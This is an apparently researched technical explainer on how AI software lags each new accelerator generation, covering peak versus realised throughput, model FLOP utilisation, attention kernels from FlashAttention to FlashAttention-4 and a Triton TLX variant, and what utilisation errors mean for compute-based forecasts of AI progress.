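# How AI software lags new accelerator generations, and what the lag means for compute-based forecasts

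## Peak throughput, realised throughput and where forecasts use them

Software lag is the time between the volume deployment of a new generation of AI accelerators and the point at which programs reach most of the speed they will ever get from them. Accelerators are chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's and AMD's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Their makers advertise peak throughput, the most arithmetic operations per second a chip could do. Realised throughput, the useful operations per second that a program achieves, is lower, and it tends to be lowest in the first months, before engineers have rewritten their programs for the new design.

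Many forecasters of AI progress estimate training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model, from the number of chips. They multiply that number by peak throughput, the share of the peak that they expect programs to reach, and training time. They then use training compute to estimate how capable the model will be. A forecaster who assumes that new chips have mature software from the day of delivery will expect too much compute too early. The size of the error depends on how far performance with early software falls short of performance with mature software, and on how fast engineers close that gap.

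### From model code to chip

A language model is, computationally, a long series of matrices whose entries are the model's parameters. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the accelerators take a batch of text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and multiply through the matrices to predict each next token. The backward pass goes through the same matrices in reverse to work out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. The accelerators then update all the parameters. A large training run spreads this work over thousands of chips, which have to exchange partial results in every step.

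Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's GPUs do it in special units called tensor cores, which supply nearly all of the chip's peak throughput. According to Patel and Chen (2025), in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution*, NVIDIA added them in 2017 to reduce the energy spent on issuing instructions. Issuing an instruction took about 30 picojoules, while the 16-bit multiply-and-add it triggered took only 1.5. Using one instruction to multiply two small matrices saves most of that overhead.

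A kernel is a program that runs one operation on an accelerator, such as matrix multiplication or attention (the operation by which a language model relates each token to the others). Model designers usually write code in a framework such as PyTorch rather than writing kernels themselves. For each operation, the framework calls a kernel from an NVIDIA library (cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, cuDNN for attention and other neural-network operations) or has a compiler generate one. A communication library, NCCL on NVIDIA's chips, moves data between accelerators. At the lowest level, a compiler translates the kernel into PTX, an instruction set that NVIDIA carries over from one generation to the next, and then into machine code for the specific chip.

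Ordinary code written for old chips runs on new ones, but code for the tensor cores may not, because NVIDIA has repeatedly changed their instructions. Patel and Chen trace the changes. On the V100 of 2017, a group of 8 threads (parallel strands of a program) issued a matrix instruction together. The A100 required 32 threads and the H100 required 128, which could do other work while the tensor cores ran. On Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, a single thread starts the multiplication and the result goes into a new kind of on-chip memory. According to PyTorch's *FlexAttention FlashAttention-4*, the best attention kernel for the H100 did not work on Blackwell because the new chips no longer have the matrix instruction it relied on.

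Much smaller mismatches also reduce speed. A GPU divides its work among identical units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The GB200 had 152 SMs in the tests of *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), while the B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 148. If a kernel starts slightly more groups of threads than there are SMs, the few left over run in a second round while most of the chip sits idle. In this case, recompiling the kernel for the B300 was enough to fix the problem.

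### How the peak comes about

The peak is a product of three numbers. For the B200 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, they are the operations that one core block can do per clock cycle, the number of core blocks and the clock rate:

8,192 × 148 × 1.85 billion per second ≈ 2.24 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

NVIDIA states a peak of 2.25 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a TFLOP/s is a thousandth of that). *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) inferred the figure of 8,192 operations per clock per core block from that stated peak. The figure fits a pattern of doubling, from 1,024 on the V100 to 2,048 on the A100 and 4,096 on the H100.

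Peak throughput does not depend on the program being run. It assumes that every tensor core has work in every cycle and that the clock speed holds. But chips slow down when they reach their power limit, and different versions of the same design run at different clock speeds. The GB200 with 152 core blocks had a reported maximum clock of 2,062 MHz, which would make its peak 2.57 PFLOP/s. A kernel that realises 1.5 PFLOP/s reaches 67% of the B200's stated peak, or 58% of the peak calculated for this GB200.

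Sparsity is a more common source of error. NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip half of the multiplications if half of the entries in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern. Training runs normally use dense matrices, which lack such zeros, but datasheets often quote the sparse rate, which is twice as high. NVIDIA lists 360 PFLOP/s in BF16 for its GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell GPUs to work as one unit, but according to a footnote, tensor core figures are "with sparsity unless otherwise noted". For the rack of the next generation, Rubin, it lists 288 PFLOP/s, which is a dense figure according to the footnote. The Rubin rack is therefore 1.6 times as fast as the GB300 rack, whose dense rate is 180 PFLOP/s, but a reader who skips the footnotes would conclude that it is a fifth slower.

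The peaks below are NVIDIA's own, all dense and all per GPU. *Attn-QAT* (2026) collects them in one place.

| Accelerator | Volume deployment | Peak in BF16 (TFLOP/s) | Relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 312 | |
| H100 | October 2022 to early 2023 | 989 | 3.2× |
| B200 | during 2025 | 2,250 | 2.3× |
| GB300 | by January 2026 | about 2,500 | 1.1× |
| Rubin | quarter to 25 October 2026 | 4,000 | 1.6× |

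The release dates are less certain than the peak throughput figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, dates the A100 to 14 May 2020, when customers could first buy or rent one. The H100 has no single equivalent date. Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA: H100 Hopper Accelerator Now in Full Production*, reported in September 2022 that server makers would ship the first systems in October, with NVIDIA's own systems to follow in early 2023. The best source for dating the B200 is Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which puts the changeover to Blackwell in 2025. By January 2026 the B300, the GPU inside the GB300, already brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Rubin's first quarter of production shipments ended on 25 October 2026 and was worth nearly $20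 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. NVIDIA says its largest cloud customers brought the systems into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous platform, but this doesn't show how much of their peak throughput the systems reach.

The table's 1.1× step for the GB300 reflects a difference between versions of Blackwell more than progress. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* notes that BF16 throughput is unchanged from the GB200, and that the gains are in memory and in a 4-bit format. NVIDIA describes Rubin's tensor cores as twice as fast per clock, but that can hardly be true of BF16. With 224 core blocks each doing 16,384 operations per clock, Rubin would reach 4 PFLOP/s at only 1.1 GHz. At the old rate of 8,192, it would need 2.2 GHz, which is close to Blackwell's clock speed. The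 doubling presumably applies to narrower formats, where the peak has grown much faster.

### Utilisation and MFU

Utilisation is realised throughput divided by peak throughput in a stated number format. The format matters because halving the number of bits per value usually at least doubles the peak, which at least halves the utilisation of a program that runs at the same speed.

The usual measure for a whole training run is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which counts only the operations that the model itself requires. To save memory, many runs discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. MFU excludes this repeated work, even though it keeps the tensor cores busy.

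Calculating MFU requires an estimate of the operations the model needs, which for training a language model is approximately 6 per parameter per token. The forward pass takes 2, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes 4. This approximation ignores the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, only the active parameters are counted.

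For example, a model with 100 billion parameters might train on 1,000 B200s at 1.5 million tokens per second. Each token requires 6 × 10¹¹ operations, so the run performs 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. The combined peak of the chips is 1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵, or 2.25 × 10¹⁸, operations per second, so the MFU is 40%.

### What keeps programs below the peak

The roofline model is the standard tool for bounding how fast a kernel can run. A kernel has to perform operations and move bytes to and from memory. Dividing the number of operations by peak throughput gives the minimum time for arithmetic, and dividing the number of bytes by memory bandwidth gives the minimum time for data traffic. The kernel takes at least the longer of these two times, even if arithmetic and data traffic overlap perfectly.

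A GB300 has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, so a kernel has to do more than 300 operations per byte moved to keep the tensor cores busy. Multiplying two square matrices with N rows in BF16 takes 2N³ operations and moves at least 6N² bytes, or at most N/3 operations per byte. With N = 4,096 that is well over a thousand, and arithmetic speed is the limit. With N = 512 it is about 170, and memory bandwidth limits any kernel to 55% of the peak. Adding two matrices takes one operation for every six bytes and runs at a tiny fraction of the peak on any accelerator.

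For new chips, the comparison has to include any other unit that might limit speed. Zadouri and colleagues do this for the units inside a core block. Between the H100 and the B200, the tensor cores doubled their operations per clock, but the fast memory beside them still delivers 128 bytes per clock, and the unit that computes exponentials, which attention needs in large numbers, still computes 16 per clock. A kernel that kept every unit evenly busy on the H100 will therefore leave the tensor cores waiting on the B200. Engineers have to reorganise the kernel around whichever unit is now the slowest, as well as port it, and this accounts for a good part of the software lag.

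The roofline is an upper limit on throughput. Real programs stay below it because it leaves out the time it takes to launch a kernel, pauses while one kernel waits for another's output, and the time chips spend waiting for other chips. In their description of Rubin, NVIDIA's engineers write that peak compute alone is not enough and present hardware changes that let a kernel start as soon as part of its input is ready.

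Throughput also depends on the shape of the matrices. In *From Roofline to Ruggedness*, Chatterjee (2026) timed BF16 matrix multiplication on an Intel graphics card, the Arc B580, for 32,768 combinations of matrix dimensions between 128 and 4,096. The card's peak is 116.5 TFLOP/s. The best shape reached 110.8, or 95% of the peak, and announcements tend to quote figures of this kind. The mean over all shapes was 58.7, about half of the peak, and only 1.4% of the shapes exceeded 100. Increasing one dimension by 128 could change the throughput by 30%.

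Most of the unevenness comes from tiling. The kernel cuts the output matrix into tiles of 256 by 256. A matrix 896 columns wide needs four tiles across, and the last is half empty, so an eighth of the work is wasted. At 1,024 columns all four are full. Chatterjee then improved the software by choosing among six tile sizes for each shape and padding or splitting awkward matrices. Mean throughput rose by 30%, but the best single result, with a free choice of tile size, was 112.1 TFLOP/s, barely more than before, so the headline figure showed almost none of the improvement.

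Chatterjee works for Intel and measured an Intel consumer card with 12 GB of memory, so the percentages do not transfer to an H100. The sweep also includes many matrices too small to matter in large-scale training, which pull the mean down. But every accelerator that processes matrices in tiles has the same problem to some degree, and a percentage of peak is hard to interpret without knowing which matrix shapes it covers.

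### Gap at launch, lag and residual gap

People often confuse three quantities when they discuss chips that fall short of their specifications. The gap at launch is the difference between peak and realised throughput when a generation is first deployed in volume. The residual gap is what remains of that difference once the software has matured. Software lag is the time it takes for the gap at launch to shrink to nearly the residual gap.

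Suppose a chip has a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s, and training runs realise 250 at first, 400 after a year, and never more than 420. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are not unrealistic. The gap between peak and realised throughput is 750 at launch and the residual gap is 580, so better software recovers 170. If "most" of the eventual throughput means 90% of it, which is 378, then the lag is a little under a year. A forecaster who assumes 42% utilisation throughout will be about right for most of the chip's life but will overstate throughput in its first months by about two thirds. A forecaster who attributes the whole 750 to lag will expect throughput to reach 1,000 eventually, when it never exceeds 420.

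The lag is hard to measure in practice. Its start date can be uncertain by several months, as with the H100. The end date is harder to determine, because the software's final performance on a chip is known only after it stops improving, which may not have happened yet for Blackwell and Rubin.

### The forecaster's identity

The equation that links all this to forecasts is short:

training compute = chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time

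Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, estimates the compute used to train OpenAI's image model iGPT-L. OpenAI had disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100 has a peak of 125 TFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Multiplying these figures by a utilisation of 0.3, which Epoch AI had to assume, gives 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

For models that already exist, training operations can also be calculated from the number of parameters and tokens. Epoch AI prefers this method where the information is available because it needs no guess about utilisation. The two methods should agree. If the model with 100 billion parameters trains for 10 million seconds (just under four months), it processes 15 trillion tokens. At 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, that gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The hardware calculation, 1,000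 chips × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁷ seconds, gives the same total. But a forecast based on chip supply has no parameters or tokens to count yet, so it has to use the hardware method and guess the utilisation.

Forecasters usually count chips in H100-equivalents, a unit that converts other accelerators by their peak throughput relative to one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on dense 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By this measure, the world's total had passed 15 million by January 2026. The unit does not account for utilisation, so a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s from the day it is delivered, however much of its throughput software can use and even if it has not been installed. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications.

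Counting compute in 8-bit operations rather than another format used to make little difference, because peaks in different formats rose more or less together. The difference is large for Rubin. A Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100s by its 8-bit peak and 4.0 by its BF16 peak, so the H100 equivalent of a shipment can vary by about a factor of two depending on the format in which customers will train. Peak counts can also be too low. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit peak compute grew 2.6-fold. The index behind that estimate also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

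Capability depends on more than the number of operations, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer of them. Many forecasts therefore use effective compute as their yardstick:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

An error in utilisation enters through the first factor and carries through the rest of the calculation. If a forecaster assumes 40% and the chips reach 30%, the estimates of physical and effective compute are both a third too high. If the forecaster has also overestimated the compute of past models by a third, the assumed relation between compute and capability is off by the same amount, and the two errors cancel. They do not cancel if utilisation drops each time the industry moves to a new generation and recovers afterwards, because the error is then largest for the newest chips, which make up a large part of a fast-growing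 fleet.

Forecasts can also count the same progress twice. A faster kernel does the same operations in less time, so it belongs under utilisation, whereas a training method that needs fewer operations belongs under algorithmic efficiency. The two are easy to keep apart if one measures algorithmic progress in operations. If one measures it in dollars or chip-hours per unit of capability, the figure already includes kernel improvements, and a forecast that also lets utilisation rise will count them twice.

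## Attention kernels from the A100 to the B200

Engineers have published dated measurements of the fastest attention kernels on three generations of NVIDIA chips: the A100, the H100 and the B200. These measurements can be used to track the software lag for a single operation. Attention is harder to optimize than plain matrix multiplication, which needs little besides tensor cores and a steady supply of data. Attention also needs exponentials, which run on a separate unit.

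### Two matrix multiplications with a softmax between them

For each token, a model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of every token it may look at, which gives one score per pair. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, and the token's output is the average of the values under those weights. If the text has N tokens and each vector has d entries (d is the head dimension, usually 64 or 128), the queries, keys and values form matrices Q, K and V with N rows and d columns. Attention is then:

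S = QKᵀ

P = softmax(S), row by row

O = PV

Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ divided by the sum of all such terms in its row, so the weights in a row add up to 1. Kernels first subtract the row's largest score from every score in the row to keep the exponentials from overflowing. This doesn't change the weights, because the subtraction cancels out in the division. Language models that generate text use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so about half of S doesn't need to be computed.

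The two multiplications take 4N²d operations. A straightforward program runs each step as its own kernel. It writes S to the chip's main memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes P and reads it back for the second multiplication. In a 16-bit format this moves 8N² bytes, so with d = 128 the program does 64 operations per byte. An A100 with 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth needs 156 operations per byte to keep its tensor cores busy, and an H100 needs 295. By the roofline model, the program can therefore reach at most 41% of peak throughput on the A100 and 22% on the H100.

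### FlashAttention and FlashAttention-2 on the A100

Dao, Fu and colleagues removed most of this traffic with *FlashAttention* (2022). Their kernel loads blocks of Q, K and V into the small, fast memory inside the chip, does all three steps there and writes only the final output to main memory. The difficulty is that softmax needs the maximum and the sum of a whole row, while the kernel has only one block of the row at a time. It therefore keeps a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ and a running output O, and updates them with each new block of scores s and values v:

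m′ = max(m, largest new score)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) · ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

O′ = e^(m − m′) · O + Σ e^(s − m′) · v

When a new block raises the maximum score from m to m′, the kernel multiplies everything it has accumulated by e^(m − m′). If the maximum rises from 2 to 5, for instance, the factor is e⁻³, or about 0.05. Dividing O by ℓ after the last block then gives the exact result. The corrections took little time on the A100 but became a problem on later chips.

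FlashAttention ran two to four times as fast as standard attention implementations but still left much of the A100's capacity unused. It reached 30–50% of the chip's peak throughput in the forward pass and 25–35% in the backward pass, while good matrix multiplication kernels reached 80–90% (Dao, 2023, *FlashAttention-2*).

Dao traced the shortfall to operations outside the tensor cores and to how the kernel divided its work. On the A100, an ordinary arithmetic operation takes 16 times as long as one on the tensor cores, so FlashAttention-2 waits until the end to divide by the softmax denominator, ℓ. The original kernel gave each attention head to one group of threads, called a thread block. With long texts and small batches, there were too few blocks to occupy the A100's 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), so FlashAttention-2 also splits each text among several blocks. Within a block, the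 original kernel divided the keys among smaller groups of threads, called warps, which then had to exchange partial sums through shared memory, the fast memory beside the tensor cores. FlashAttention-2 divides the queries instead, so each warp can finish its own rows without that exchange.

FlashAttention-2 reached up to 230 TFLOP/s in the forward pass, or 73% of the A100's peak, and up to 63% in the backward pass. Dao published it in July 2023, several months after the H100 went on sale and just over three years after the A100 did. Researchers needed those three years to find an algorithm that suited the A100. Porting explains little of the delay, since the chip's instructions had not changed.

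### The H100: old code at a third of the peak

Dao also ran FlashAttention-2 unchanged on an H100, where it reached up to 335 TFLOP/s over the forward and backward passes together, about 34% of the chip's peak. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) gives 35%, compared with 80–90% for matrix multiplication on the same chip. Replacing A100s with H100s in mid-2023 while keeping this kernel therefore multiplied peak throughput by 3.2 but attention throughput by only roughly 1.5.

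Shah and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to FlashAttention-2's use of the A100's tensor core instructions, which still work on the H100 but do not make full use of its new tensor cores. They consider it a more fundamental problem that the algorithm is designed as if the chip did one thing at a time. The H100's tensor cores can run in the background while a program does other work, and so can a dedicated unit that computes memory addresses and copies whole blocks of data. A program that starts a multiplication and then waits for the result gains nothing from this overlap.

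In FlashAttention-3, one group of 128 threads only fetches data while two other groups compute, according to *Sim-FA*, a paper on simulating such kernels (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The two computing groups take turns, so one uses the tensor cores for matrix multiplications while the other works on its softmax. Shah and colleagues report that this alternation raised throughput from 570 to between 620 and 640 TFLOP/s in one setting. Each computing group also starts computing the scores for the next block before it finishes the softmax of the current one. In a separate test, the complete kernel reached 661 TFLOP/s. It reached 582 without the overlap inside each group, and 570 without the division into fetching and computing threads.

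FlashAttention-3 reached up to 740 TFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, 75% of the peak. It was up to 2.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, and up to 1.5 times as fast as a version of FlashAttention-2 that already used H100 instructions and was written in Triton, a Python-based language and compiler for kernels. If both maximum speedups came from the same setting, the new instructions alone contributed a factor of about 1.3 and the reorganisation 1.5.

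A year earlier, Dao had predicted that new instructions would bring another 1.5 to 2 times speedup on the H100. Shah and colleagues measured speedups of 1.5 to 2.0 times in the forward pass and 1.5 to 1.75 times in the backward pass. An expert could therefore estimate in advance, and fairly accurately, how much of the gap was recoverable, although Dao did not say how long recovering it would take.

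FlashAttention-3 came out in July 2024, 17 to 21 months after the first H100 systems shipped. Users of NVIDIA's own library waited less, since cuDNN 9 already had an attention kernel that used H100 instructions. FlashAttention-3 kept improving after its release. FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates kernels for unusual variants of attention, started at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed and later fell to about 60%, even though both had improved. FlashAttention-3 cannot have gained that much in its best case, where it already ran at 75% of the chip's peak speed, so most of the gain must have come in other cases. One later improvement was to start the longest pieces of work first. Zadouri and colleagues measured gains of 4–14% from this on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

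### Why doubling the tensor cores does not double the speed

Counting the clock cycles for one tile of attention shows how doubling the tensor cores' operations per clock, but not the exponential unit's, affects a kernel. For a tile with 128 queries, 128 keys and a head dimension of 128, each of the two matrix multiplications needs 2 × 128³ operations, about 4.2 million, and the softmax needs 128², or 16,384, exponentials. Per clock, one SM does 4,096 tensor core operations on the H100 and 8,192 on the B200, and 16 exponentials on either.

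| Clock cycles per tile | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Two matrix multiplications | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Total, one after the other | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| Total, fully overlapped | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Highest possible utilisation, one after the other | 67% | 50% |

A kernel that runs the steps one after the other is only 1.5 times as fast per clock on each SM of the B200 as on the H100, and its maximum utilisation falls from 67% to 50%. The B200 also has more SMs (148 against 132) and a slightly higher clock, so the kernel runs about 1.7 times as fast overall, while peak throughput is 2.3 times as high.

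With full overlap, attention gets the whole benefit of the doubled matrix throughput, but the exponential unit has no idle time left. On the H100 that unit could be idle half of the time without delaying the tensor cores, whereas on the B200 any pause in the exponentials delays the next multiplication. FlashAttention-3 reached 75% on the H100, above the 67% limit without overlap, so it must have overlapped the exponentials with the matrix multiplications. If the A100 also did 16 exponentials per clock, its limit without overlap was 80%, because its matrix work took 4,096 cycles. That would explain how FlashAttention-2 could reach 73% there without elaborate overlapping.

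The balance between matrix work and exponentials depends on the head dimension. At a head dimension of 64, the matrix work halves while the number of exponentials stays the same. The fully overlapped tile then takes 1,024 cycles on both chips, so the doubled tensor cores bring no gain per clock.

These percentages are upper limits, and real kernels fall short of them. The calculation omits the time for shared memory, which is 768 cycles for the same tile on the B200, though a kernel can overlap this with other work. It also omits the search for each row's maximum, the sums, the corrections to the running output and the conversion to BF16, all of which run on the general arithmetic units. It assumes that threads never wait for each other and that the row of tiles is long enough to make the time spent starting and finishing the kernel negligible. Zadouri and colleagues, whose analysis supplies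 the B200 figures, also leave out traffic in the registers and in the larger cache.

### FlashAttention-4

The B200 could still run FlashAttention-2, which was written for the A100, but not FlashAttention-3. On the H100, threads hold the results of matrix multiplications in their registers, which leaves little room for anything else. The B200 has a separate memory for these results, called tensor memory, with 256 KB per SM.

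Spector, Singhal and colleagues (2025) also found, in *ThunderKittens Now on Blackwells!*, that the tensor cores reach full speed only on tiles of at least 128 by 128. A 64 by 64 tile runs at a quarter of that speed. By the same rule, the H100's 64 by 128 format would run at half speed, which would cancel the benefit of the doubled tensor cores.

FlashAttention-4 processes two tiles of 128 queries at a time and alternates between them, as its predecessor did. Because the scores are now stored in tensor memory, one thread can read a whole row and find its maximum without exchanging data with other threads. A separate group of threads corrects the running output, so the softmax threads don't have to stop to do so.

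To relieve the exponential unit, the kernel computes some of the exponentials on the general arithmetic units instead. It expresses them as powers of 2 and splits each exponent into a whole number n and a fraction f. Multiplying by 2ⁿ only requires an addition to the exponent bits of the floating-point number. For the fraction, a polynomial is enough:

2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

The polynomial is off by at most 0.009%, whereas rounding to BF16 causes errors of up to 0.39% anyway. The kernel uses it for only 10–25% of the exponentials, because the polynomial takes up registers that the threads need for other work. At 25%, the time the exponential unit spends on each tile falls from 1,024 cycles to 768.

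The kernel also skips most corrections of the running output. FlashAttention's update multiplies the output by e^(m − m′) whenever the maximum rises. FlashAttention-4 rescales the output only if the correction would exceed a factor of 256, and otherwise keeps the old maximum. The final division uses the same maximum, so the result is still correct.

The backward pass is limited by shared memory instead. Its five matrix multiplications per tile take 2,560 cycles, but shared memory traffic takes 3,328, so the tensor cores can be busy at most 77% of the time. Blackwell lets two thread groups carry out one multiplication together, with each loading only half of one of the inputs. Zadouri and colleagues use this mode to cut shared memory traffic to 2,688 cycles, which raises the limit to 95%.

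In its developers' tests, FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 TFLOP/s on a B200, 71% of the peak; their blog post of March 2026 gives 1,605. In the forward pass, it was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of NVIDIA's cuDNN library and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel that used B200 instructions. If these ratios held at the best result, cuDNN would reach 55–65% of the peak and Triton 27–34%, about the same share as FlashAttention-2 reached on the H100.

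An appendix to the paper lists the test chip as a B100, a different model, but the result also holds on a B200. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) ran a later version of the kernel on a B200, with small corrections of their own, and measured 1,582 TFLOP/s.

In the same measurements, typical speeds were well below the best case. FlashAttention-4 averaged 1,185 TFLOP/s, or 53% of the peak, over 24 combinations of text length, masking and direction (forward or backward). With causal attention over 1,024 tokens, the forward pass reached only 720 TFLOP/s. For training with causal attention over 8,192 tokens, the overall speed across the forward and backward passes works out to about 1,217 TFLOP/s, or 54% of the peak. The 54% includes, as useful work, one matrix multiplication that the backward pass repeats only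 to save memory. Excluding it lowers the figure to 46%.

### Dating the lag on the B200

On 15 March 2025, Spector and colleagues at Stanford wrote that they had been working with some B200s for a few weeks. Their attention kernels already nearly matched cuDNN on the B200 and ran up to twice as fast there as FlashAttention-3 did on the H100. If FlashAttention-3 was running at its published best of 740 TFLOP/s, their kernels reached at most 1,480 TFLOP/s, or 66% of the B200's peak.

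Zadouri and colleagues first released code for FlashAttention-4 around July 2025. They then worked with NVIDIA to bring its techniques into cuDNN, beginning with versions 9.13 and 9.14. By March 2026, the latest cuDNN was about as fast as FlashAttention-4. Version 9.13 may already have contained some of the new techniques, so their comparison with it may understate the progress since launch.

The table counts the B200's months from March 2025 and the H100's from its first systems in October 2022 to early 2023.

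| Accelerator | Kernel | Months after deployment | Best forward pass, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FlashAttention | 24 | 30–50% |
| A100 | FlashAttention-2 | 38 | 73% |
| H100 | FlashAttention-2 | about 5 to 9 | about 35% |
| H100 | FlashAttention-3 | about 17 to 21 | 75% |
| B200 | ThunderKittens | 0 | at most about 66% |
| B200 | FlashAttention-4, as published | 12 | 71% |
| B200 | Triton TLX | 18 | 79% |

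The last row comes from a September 2026 draft by Stashuk and colleagues at Meta and Colfax Research, which shows that attention could still be made faster. They rebuilt FlashAttention-4's design in TLX, an extension of Triton that gives programmers control over the chip's asynchronous features. For unmasked attention, their kernel subtracts the same fixed number from every score instead of a running maximum, which removes all the corrections. It also computes every exponential with an approximation that takes little compute, instead of using the exponential unit.

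On average, their kernels were 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 across the 24 cases. The unmasked forward pass was 13.0% faster, with a maximum of 1,787 TFLOP/s, and the unmasked backward pass was 10.4% faster. Causal attention, which language models use, was only 3.1% faster over both passes, and its forward pass was 1.5% slower.

The speedup reduces precision, because the approximate exponentials are up to 6.9% too large. Most of this error cancels when they are divided by the row's sum, but the largest relative error in one of the unmasked gradients was still about six times that of FlashAttention-4. The fixed number also works only while the scores stay within a certain range. Stashuk and colleagues tested on random inputs rather than in a training run, and they have not released the code. Part of the 7.3% gain may therefore not carry over to real training.

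The tensor cores are almost never idle in the unmasked forward pass. In a profile at a power limit of 750 W, they were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so a perfect kernel would be only 3.7% faster at the same clock speed. However, in a benchmark at that power limit, the TLX kernel averaged an estimated 1,128 TFLOP/s, half of the stated peak. FlashAttention-4 averaged 988 TFLOP/s in the same benchmark, compared with 1,508 in the tests at 1,000 W. The two benchmarks differ in more than power, but if the tensor cores are busy 96% of the time and deliver half of their peak, they are presumably running at a much lower clock speed than the peak assumes. Much of the TLX kernel's remaining gap would then come from limits on power and heat rather than from software.

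The length of the lag depends on which software is measured. If the 1,787 TFLOP/s is close to the final figure for the B200, FlashAttention-4 had reached 90% of that figure (1,608 TFLOP/s) by March 2026 at the latest, a year after the first outside use. The best kernels of March 2025 may already have reached about 80%. On the H100, users of the FlashAttention library had less than half of the eventual throughput for well over a year. The lag seems to have shortened from one generation to the next, but this compares only two cases, and NVIDIA's early work on cuDNN accounts for a good part of the difference.

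Unusual variants of attention took longer to optimize. On Blackwell, FlexAttention first relied on Triton kernels, and its speed gap to cuDNN, which had been small on older chips, became what PyTorch calls "a chasm". Connecting FlexAttention to FlashAttention-4 made the forward pass of standard attention 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast on a GB200. A researcher with a new attention design may have been getting a third of the available speed long after users of the standard design were getting nearly all of it.

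### Faster exponentials in Blackwell Ultra

NVIDIA also changed the hardware in Blackwell Ultra, the version of Blackwell in the B300 and GB300, which computes 32 exponentials per clock cycle per SM, twice as many as the B200. The exponentials in the tile calculation now take 512 cycles, so a kernel without overlap needs 1,536 cycles instead of 2,048. The same code therefore runs a third faster, and its utilisation limit rises to 67%, the same as on the H100.

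In February 2026, NVIDIA measured 10.0 trillion exponential operations per second on its GB300 and 4.9 trillion on its GB200. The forward pass of attention in FP8, an 8-bit format, was about 35% faster on the GB300. FP8 benefits more than BF16 from faster exponentials because it halves the matrix work again, to 512 cycles per tile, while the exponentials still take 1,024 on the GB200. These cycle counts imply a speedup of 1.5 times if the matrix work and exponentials don't overlap and 2 times if they overlap perfectly, so the measured 1.35 is below both. NVIDIA also advertises "up to 2x faster attention compute", which matches only the case of perfect overlap. Attention in 4-bit formats would depend even more on the speed of the exponential unit.

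The faster exponential unit made some of the software work unnecessary, because avoiding the unit no longer helps much. Stashuk and colleagues repeated their comparison on a GB300, with texts of 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. Their kernel's forward pass was 1.2% faster than FlashAttention-4's with causal attention. Their combined figures imply that it was about 1% slower without a mask, compared with 13% faster on the B200.

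This complicates measurements of software lag. If attention runs faster on "Blackwell" in 2026 than in 2025, some of the improvement comes from better kernels and some from a different chip with almost the same BF16 peak. Zadouri and colleagues tuned FlashAttention-4 for the B200, and in March 2026 they still described the newer chips as not yet widely available, despite the chips' large sales.

### How much of a training run is attention

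A slow attention kernel delays training only in proportion to the time the run spends on attention. Dao counts the usual 6 operations per parameter for each token, plus 12 × layers × hidden size × text length for attention. The hidden size is the length of the vector that represents a token between layers. A standard transformer has about 12 × hidden size² parameters per layer, so the ratio of attention operations to all other operations is the text length divided by 6 times the hidden size, or half that with causal attention.

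In a model with a hidden size of 8,192, causal attention over texts of 8,192 tokens adds about 8% to the operations in the rest of the model. If attention runs at 35% of the peak, as FlashAttention-2 does on the H100, and everything else runs at 70%, doubling the speed of attention makes the whole run 8% faster. With texts of 32,768 tokens, it makes the run 25% faster.

Dao's measurements on A100s also show larger gains on longer texts. Replacing FlashAttention with FlashAttention-2 raised the training throughput of a model with 2.7 billion parameters from 189 to 205 TFLOP/s per chip (8%) on texts of 2,000 tokens, and from 175 to 225 TFLOP/s per chip (29%) on texts of 8,000 tokens.

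## Training on the H100, 2023 to 2025

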